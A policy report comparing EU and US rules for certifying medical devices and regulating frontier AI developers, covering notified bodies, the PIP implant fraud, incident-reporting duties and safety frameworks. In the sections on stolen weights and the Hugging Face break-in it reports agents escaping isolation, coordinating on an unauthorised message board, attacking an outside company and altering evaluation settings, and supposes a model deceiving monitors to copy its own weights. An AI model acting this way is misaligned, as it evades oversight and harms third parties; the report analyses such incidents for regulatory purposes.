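The quality of the single assessment depends on the notified body that carries it out. Since the 1990s, a manufacturer has been able to choose a notified body in any member state, and every other state has had to accept the certificate. In 2012 there were about 80 notified bodies. Manufacturers paid them, and each country's authorities supervised the bodies based there, some much more strictly than others.

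Two cases show that requiring certifiers to prove their competence first was weak protection against a race to the bottom in medical devices. Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that this requirement keeps competition between certifiers from causing such a race.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits, so PIP's staff had time to hide the silicone and the paperwork. The auditors checked the quality system and the design documents but did not test the implants.

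French surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures, and in March 2010 government inspectors found the industrial silicone. France took the implants off the market, but about 300,000 women worldwide had already received them. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

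Any auditor would have struggled to detect PIP's fraud from documents. TÜV Rheinland was a large and well-known body, and nothing suggests that PIP chose it for being lenient. The gap was that governments accepted an audit of procedures as evidence about implants that no auditor had tested.

In the second case, in 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, posed as representatives of a manufacturer with a new hip implant. The paperwork they prepared described faults like those of a metal hip that the American company DePuy had withdrawn in 2010 after it failed in many patients. The reporters still found notified bodies willing to help the fictitious implant reach the European market.

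A manufacturer needed approval from only one body, so stricter bodies elsewhere did little to protect patients in their own countries. The test shows that a manufacturer could have sought out a lenient assessor, but not how many real manufacturers did. The implant in the test existed only on paper, so no patient could have received it.

### The reforms and the shortage of assessors

The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013. Experts from the Commission and other member states began to join the national authority when it assessed a body, and the Commission recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers. Some bodies gave up device work or lost their designation.

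The MDR, adopted in 2017, went further because legislators wanted more clinical evidence from manufacturers and a more robust assessment, according to the explanation of the 2025 proposal published by the Council of the EU. Tighter control had broad support. Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms* reports that one parliamentary committee voted 32 to 0, with four abstentions, for stricter scrutiny of notified bodies than the Commission had proposed.

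Under the MDR, a notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. For some of the riskiest implants, independent experts also review the notified body's clinical assessment. Either check would have made PIP's fraud harder, although a determined company might still have fooled the experts.

Every notified body had to apply again under the MDR. Fewer than 60 were still working under the old rules by 2018, and only about 20 had qualified under the MDR when it took effect in May 2021. By late 2022, manufacturers had submitted roughly 8,000 MDR applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The number of bodies has since recovered to around 50.

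The EU responded by repeatedly extending manufacturers' deadline for obtaining new certificates, as A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* describes. Older devices therefore stayed on sale under certificates from the system that the reforms were meant to replace, but new devices got no extension. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the current revision of device law is meant to solve problems including uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices.

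Part of that revision would relax the reforms. Certificates could last indefinitely, with periodic reviews based on risk, instead of expiring after at most five years. Notified bodies could carry out some audits remotely, and authorities would no longer have to fully reassess each notified body every five years. These changes would shorten the queue. Remote audits are the riskiest change in light of the PIP case, because a company can hide silicone from a camera even more easily than from a visiting auditor.

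Stricter designation probably made forum shopping harder, since a manufacturer now has fewer bodies to choose from and other countries help check them. It also made the choice less useful, because a company that waits a year for any assessor cannot be very selective. The AI Act will give these bodies new work, and they will need staff who understand both machine learning and medicine.

### One audit for several regulators

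The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) avoids some of these problems by having regulators share less. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality management system. The EU is only an observer, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

If the company with the scan software joins, it hires an auditing organisation that the participating regulators have recognised. The auditors use ISO 13485, the international management-system standard for medical devices, and add the requirements of the countries where the company wants to sell. They write one report, which goes to all the regulators concerned. According to FDA training slides, each country decides for itself how to use the results.

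| Regulator | How it uses the audit | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Requires it for devices in classes II to IV | Decisions on whether to license a device |
| United States | Can accept it in place of a routine inspection | Product reviews, and inspections for a specific reason |
| Japan | May waive its own visit to the site | Decisions on approval |
| Australia and Brazil | Use it as evidence about the manufacturer | Decisions on approval |

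According to MasterControl, a software supplier, each regulator still carries out some inspections itself, including visits prompted by a suspected problem, follow-up visits to check that a company has corrected earlier faults, and inspections before or after the approval of a particular product. Companies also have to comply with each country's own requirements, as SimplerQMS's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* notes.

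The 1998 device annex required the FDA to trust European bodies that European authorities had chosen. In the single audit programme, the regulators assess the auditors together and work from a common standard, and a regulator that distrusts a report can still send its own inspectors. The programme therefore looks more like the revived agreement on drug inspections than like the European system, in which a certificate from one country allows a device to be sold in all the others.

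The programme saves the company several rounds of nearly identical questions about complaints, suppliers and staff training. The benefit to patients depends on how regulators use the time they save. The programme covers procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, so a regulator still needs test results to know whether the current version of the software detects bleeding.

Under the single audit, auditors' methods have converged, but each country still sets its own rules and makes its own approval decisions. A company can choose its auditor, so forum shopping is possible, but a lenient report gives it much less than a European certificate would.

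### How the FDA adopted ISO 13485

For decades the FDA had its own quality management rule for device manufacturers, while many other regulators used ISO 13485. On 2 February 2026 it began to apply a new rule that incorporates the 2016 edition of the standard. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* explains that the agency found its earlier requirements and those of ISO 13485 substantially similar when taken as a whole.

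The company with the scan software can now use the same core system for the FDA, the single audit programme and the MDR. The EU has cited a version of ISO 13485 as a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the parts of the MDR it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status under the AI Act. The difference makes sense because the committee behind ISO 13485 wrote it for companies that have to satisfy medical regulators.

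The FDA kept control of its requirements. It kept or added a few of its own provisions to avoid gaps and conflicts with other American law, according to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026). These include requirements on complaint records and labels. If ISO revises the standard, the FDA will decide whether to adopt the changes, which it can do only by amending its rule. Colorado's repealed AI law, by contrast, automatically referred to the latest version of NIST's framework.

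An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from FDA inspection. The FDA doesn't require or issue these certificates. Its inspectors choose which companies to visit based on risk and check compliance with American law, while private auditors visit every year and check conformity with the standard. A certified company can still expect an FDA inspection if hospitals report that its device missed many bleeds.

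Alignment gave the FDA the power to demand more company records. Under the old rule, inspectors normally could not demand a company's internal audits, supplier audits or minutes of management reviews. The new rule removes this exemption. The FDA argues that this adds no burden because manufacturers already have to show these records to other regulators. Some companies may write more cautious internal audits now that inspectors can read them, which would make the audits less useful.

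Medical devices that contain AI are the clearest case so far of requirements converging. The FDA's rule now shares most of its text with the standard that other regulators use, although practice may differ because the FDA inspects in its own way. There is no sign of a gap or of forum shopping.

### When the software changes after approval

A certificate suits a product whose design stays the same, such as a hip implant, but AI software may change after approval. Suppose several hospitals buy new CT scanners that produce slightly different images, and the AI software that reads them begins to miss small bleeds. The company can correct this by retraining the model on images from the new scanners. Requiring a new approval for every retraining would leave patients relying on the worse version while they wait, but requiring none would let a company replace most of an approved model without anyone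 checking the result.

US and European regulators approve some changes to medical devices that contain AI in advance. The FDA does this through a document it calls a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The company first describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners. It then explains how it will collect the data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a retrained model passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. Otherwise,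 the company has to keep the old version or try again.

A manufacturer cannot use the plan to turn the software into a different product. Retraining the software to recognise bleeding on new scanners could fall within the plan, but using it to diagnose tumours would need a new FDA review.

The AI Act has a similar but shorter provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the manufacturer specified it in the technical file and the notified body assessed it at the start. MDCG advises that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. Otherwise, an update could be acceptable under the AI Act and still need approval under device law.

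The European method is less settled. The company retrains the scan software and sends out a new version, rather than letting it learn by itself in the hospital, so the AI Act's provision on learning systems may not cover it. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification should help, because it excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, but the MDR has its own test for changes. When MDCG published its advice, the Commission still had to write guidelines on substantial modifications. MDCG expected future EU guidance on change plans to draw on work by an international forum of device regulators.

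The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. In the United States, one agency reviews every plan and can compare them. In the EU, the company's notified body reviews its plan, and another body might accept a wider range of changes or a lower pass mark. Change plans could therefore revive the old incentive to look for a lenient assessor, and the choice of assessor would now affect future versions of a product as well as the first.

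How well a plan protects patients depends on its tests, no matter who approves it. If a plan requires a new version to find at least 95% of all bleeds, a retrained model could meet this target while missing more bleeds in children than before, because children make up a small share of the test cases. A better plan would set a separate minimum for each important group of patients and require the company to monitor the results after release. The company would still run the tests itself, so the regulator or notified body would normally discover a bad update only after release, from an inspection or from hospital reports.

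The FDA and the EU are both moving toward approving changes in advance, but they don't yet agree on how to do it. Under the EU's approach, it is not always clear which updates need a new assessment. Manufacturers also have some opportunity for forum shopping among notified bodies, although there is no documented case of one doing so.

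## Frontier AI developers under EU, California, New York and Illinois rules

Medical software has a stated purpose, such as detecting bleeding on a scan, so a regulator can assess how well it does that. The largest AI models have no single purpose, and the same model can write software, explain a diagnosis or help someone attack a computer network. The EU and three US states therefore have special rules for the companies that train such models, known as frontier developers. No outside body has to approve a model before its release. The developers mostly write their own safety policies, which the laws require them to disclose and follow.

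There are four sets of rules:

- The EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how to comply.
- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from January 2027.
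- Illinois's SB 315 also applies from January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the four sets of rules in a guide it updated in July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta declined to sign the Code. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does.

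### Which developers and which risks

California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the EU has no revenue test. The AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it.

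*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few, since METR also counts Google and Anthropic among the developers these laws govern.

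A fixed threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered some of these models by including distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones, if the computing cost at least $5 million. New York removed this provision. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The EU's AI Office can act on its own when a small model turns out to be risky.

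The states share one definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
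- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Code of Practice covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as the state laws do, but it also covers harmful manipulation and sets no minimum number of casualties. For example, a developer that follows the Code has to assess the risk that a model could run thousands of false identities to persuade people not to vote. The state laws do not require this assessment, because the manipulation causes no deaths or property loss.

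CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the states. The states go further in regulating a developer's use of its own models. A large developer must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, even if it never sells the model. The EU's duties depend on whether a model is or will be on the European market.

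### Safety frameworks and reports

A safety framework describes how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, at what point it considers a model too risky, and what it does then. The three states require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, including security, incident response and the use of outside assessors.

| | EU and Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
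| Computing threshold | 10²⁵, with exceptions | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
| Outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of procedures, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

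The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that California and New York require identical frameworks. The wording differs slightly, since California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. METR therefore expects New York's frameworks to be more detailed. The difference may stay small until New York's new AI office decides how much detail is enough.

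The Code of Practice gives the regulator more information than the state laws do, but it gives the public less. A signatory has to explain to the AI Office how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and, before it puts a new model on the European market, send a report justifying why that model's risks are acceptable. It has to publish summaries only if they help to assess or reduce the risks. Under the state laws, anyone can read a developer's framework and a shorter report on each new model, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

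None of the three state laws lets an authority stop a release because the model is too dangerous. According to CSIS, New York's legislators considered a ban on deploying high-risk models but removed it from the final text. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to limit access, and another company might have released the model.

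### Evaluations, audits and fines

Under the Code, a developer should have independent experts evaluate each new frontier model, and evaluate its most capable models again at least every six months. The experts need suitable access to the model and enough computing power, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty working days before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Companies argued that even this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

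California and New York require developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to start in 2030 so that enough auditors would be available. California dropped the audits before passing the law, and New York removed a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

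Illinois kept its audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the report. If a developer commits in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons and add safeguards above a certain score, the auditor can check whether the company ran the test, added the safeguards and published a truthful summary. The auditor does not have to judge whether the test was any good or whether the model is safe.

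The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and published reports. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would examine it mainly through the developer's commitments in its framework. A developer with an unsafe model could pass the audit, just as it could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Code's evaluations examine the model itself, so they would complement the Illinois audit, which examines whether the company did what it said it would.

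The fines differ much more than the frameworks do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework. New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to bill texts from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum is $600 million.

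All three states reserve these fines for large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report serious incidents, but the laws set no fine for failing to.

California may also struggle to detect violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The AI Office at least receives a report on every model that a signatory brings to market.

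### Stolen model weights

Suppose hackers break into a large developer in March 2028, when all four sets of rules apply, and copy the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The developer discovers the theft the next day, and nobody has been hurt.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

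The same theft appears to fall outside California's reporting duty. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same words. All three states set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the incidents already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

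The answer changes if the model causes the breach, for example by deceiving the developer's monitoring software and copying its own weights to an outside server. The states require a report when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The requirement applies even if nobody is hurt.

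| Event | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | Apparently no report | Apparently no report |
| Hackers use the weights in an attack and a person dies | 5 days for the theft, 10 for the death | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The model deceives its monitors and copies its own weights | 5 days | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 72 hours, on the same condition |

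CSIS gives Illinois's deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours. In California, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while in New York and Illinois it can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

A narrow definition has some advantages. If every unauthorised login counted, a small state office would receive many reports it could do nothing with. But the theft of a frontier model's complete weights is rare and probably irreversible, and a warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen weights.

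The whistleblower part of the same California law uses a broader definition, under which a theft counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not create a duty to report.

This gap is in reporting, not in protection against theft, because each state requires the developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights and to follow that description. If the hackers succeeded because the developer had ignored its own security policy, the state could fine it. Other laws, such as those on data breaches or disclosures to investors, might require some notice.

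The EU rules partly make up for the omission, because a developer that sells in Europe has to tell the AI Office, but one that sells only in the United States might tell nobody. New York could close its gap without amending the law, because its AI office can adopt additional reporting requirements. California and Illinois would probably need new legislation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said a few agents also changed evaluation settings on its research computers.

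New York and Illinois required no report because their laws did not yet apply. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident do not seem to cover the break-in, because they require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and there is no sign that it caused any of these.

Deception of the developer is the most likely ground for a report. The agents got around their isolation, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking rather than to provoke deception. However, using a message board without permission may not count as a "deceptive technique", and OpenAI could argue that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The case for reporting still seems stronger, because 700 agents attacked an outside company. If the duty applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it.

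The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The breach affected another company's systems, and the Code may not cover every model that a developer uses only in internal tests, but a cautious signatory would have reported it. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty in July, although signatories had been expected to comply for almost a year.

Public sources do not show which reports OpenAI made. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the company could have filed one without anyone outside the state government knowing. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymized and aggregated. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

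Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank and keeps details of vulnerabilities from attackers. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reporting duty works. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". The lawsuit may reveal more about what the company told the authorities and when.

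### When a federal rule can replace a state one

A developer could soon have to report a single serious incident to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The three states could reduce this work through a form of one-way recognition. Each can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal document instead. If it breaks the federal requirements, it also breaks the state law.

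| | What the federal document can replace | Does the state still receive reports? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | Only if the federal document requires it or someone passes them on |
| New York | Incident reporting | Yes, the developer must send copies at the same time |
| Illinois | The whole Act | Only if the federal document requires it or someone passes them on |

New York's requirement to send copies is a sensible addition because it takes the developer almost no effort and the state still learns about incidents. Without such a requirement, California could accept an equally strict federal rule and end up knowing less than before.

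Illinois goes further than the other two states by letting a federal document replace everything, including the safety framework and the published reports. That document must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits that cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit covers only indirectly. A federal rule would therefore have to be slightly stricter than Illinois law to replace it.

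None of the states accepts a report to the AI Office, but another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed to recognise European rules. The bill, introduced in February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models.

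The two alternatives are far from equal. A developer that accepts the European requirements has to assess and reduce risks. The testing agreement only had to give the agency access, make evaluations possible and allow the government to release information about models already on the market. Signing such an agreement is not evidence of safety, so the bill would have left a gap by not requiring the model to do well in the tests. A developer could have kept its protection from liability even if its model was dangerous and failed every test.

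### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

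In early December, officials met the companies and set dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six will hire external auditors by 31 December. Standards for their internal controls and reviews by their boards follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have the standards they will be audited against. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but it cannot judge whether the controls are good enough until those standards are set.

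Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out. Illinois law already addresses the question on paper by requiring auditors to have expertise in frontier model safety and forbidding the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

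An audit under the accord does not automatically count in Illinois. The state can only recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a voluntary accord is probably none of these. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which could change this. Even then, Illinois would need to find equivalent rules on incident reporting as well as on audits.

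### Why the state laws look so similar

Much of the wording in the New York and Illinois laws matches California's. New York's legislature passed the original version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions.

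New York dropped its separate training-cost test, the ban on deploying high-risk models, the outside audits and the whistleblower protections. It kept the 72-hour deadline and gave a new office the power to write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, calls some of the remaining provisions a marked departure from California's. Hochul emphasised the laws' similarity, calling them a "unified benchmark", according to Global Relay.

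Illinois then used the same template and added an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. This saves developers work because they can write one framework and publish it in all three states, as long as it includes the detail that New York requires.

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, including the EU Code and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that they largely agree that developers of frontier models should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks. They disagree on which companies, models, risks and harms to cover. These differences matter when model weights are stolen, for example, because a 72-hour reporting deadline applies only if the theft counts as an incident.

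CSIS doubts that the similarities arose because the EU exported its rules. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, and many people worked on several of the texts. Bengio supported an earlier, stricter California bill before helping to write the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies also commented on nearly all of the texts.

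CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once a mild law had survived industry opposition, legislators elsewhere could copy it with little political risk. Raustiala and Victor described something similar for plant genes, where rules already in force limited what negotiators could write next. The laws are therefore converging, but mostly towards the less demanding version. Illinois is a partial exception because it started from the common text and added an audit.

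### Meta's refusal and the campaign for federal rules

Companies have little choice over which state laws apply to them. New York's law, for example, applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would still have to comply with it if it wanted customers in New York.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code looks more like forum shopping, especially since the company later signed the White House accord. But Meta still has to prove to the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act. The office may accept less from Meta than from the signatories, in which case the refusal would have gotten the company easier terms, or it may ask harder questions.

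Developers have also sought federal pre-emption, meaning federal rules that would replace the state ones. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. An executive order that December set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and linked it to federal grants. In January 2026, the Department of Justice created a task force solely to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

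An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so lasting pre-emption probably needs Congress. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill, *The Great American AI Act*. CSIS reports that it would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years and adopt much the same requirements for frontier developers as the states have. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

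There are good arguments for a single federal law. The risks cross state borders, and a company that has to notify several offices after an incident has less time to deal with it. A federal agency could also hire specialists that three state offices would otherwise compete for.

The main danger is that Congress adopts the common minimum and removes the states' additions. A federal version of SB 53 without audits would cancel Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard because it lacks verification. According to Capitol News Illinois, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation.

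Companies that prefer federal rules to state ones may want a single rulebook without wanting a weak one, but their preference is still forum shopping of the kind that Raustiala and Victor described among governments. Whether they get easier terms depends on a federal law that does not exist yet. California and New York dropped audit requirements during the legislative process, which is clearer evidence of the companies' influence. That was ordinary lobbying over the content of the rules and involved no choice between forums.

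### What developers' frameworks commit them to

The laws depend heavily on the quality of the frameworks, because a company can only break commitments that its framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see exactly where.

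The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
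| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The companies could improve most on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, and this needs no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysing the risks is harder, and even the best practices combined score only 39%.

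Nearly all the frameworks shared several weaknesses. Most companies had almost no process for finding unforeseen risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They scored what companies wrote, so a careful company would do badly if its document was short, while a long document could earn a careless company a good score. They also measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and another team might have scored some criteria differently. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, although the possible harms are part of the reason for the comparison.

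Other assessments had similar results. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites a tracker of the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. These projects come from organisations that want stricter safety measures, but they used different methods and none found a company that did well.

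Researchers at Oxford reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025, finding that companies' frameworks matched much of the EU Code. This is consistent with the low scores, because the frameworks deal with the same subjects as the Code but commit the companies to little on each.

Vague wording matters more now that the frameworks are legally binding. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which they can do without ever pausing. A company that promises to stop at a specific test score can be fined $1 million if it does not. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write less precise frameworks, although customers, staff and public criticism may push them to be more precise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

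They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, so one company lowering its standards could lead the others to do the same. SB 53 addresses part of this problem. A large developer can still weaken a commitment, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

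The December 2025 scores come from just before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline for judging whether the law improves frameworks. A fair comparison would score later frameworks on the same criteria and also check what the companies did, since a longer document could raise the score without making any model safer.

The state laws require very similar documents from developers, but they leave a gap in the reporting of stolen model weights that the EU rules only partly fill. There is no clear case of a developer avoiding strict rules by moving to a place with easier ones, though Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice and the campaign for federal pre-emption could lead to one.

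## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Several governments now have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. If the British institute has measured how well a new model can break into computers, the EU's AI Office could in principle use that result instead of repeating the test, as a regulator can use a foreign laboratory's report on a product. But it could rely on the result only if its own staff would have got roughly the same one. Since late 2024, a network of institutes has produced some evidence on whether they would.

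### The network and its exercises

The network's ten members launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The members have different aims for the network. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would use it to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement science.

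The members have published three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two models as agents for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks, 119 hacking puzzles |
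| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Runs | Not reported | One, after trial repeats in a few languages | One, but ten per hacking puzzle |
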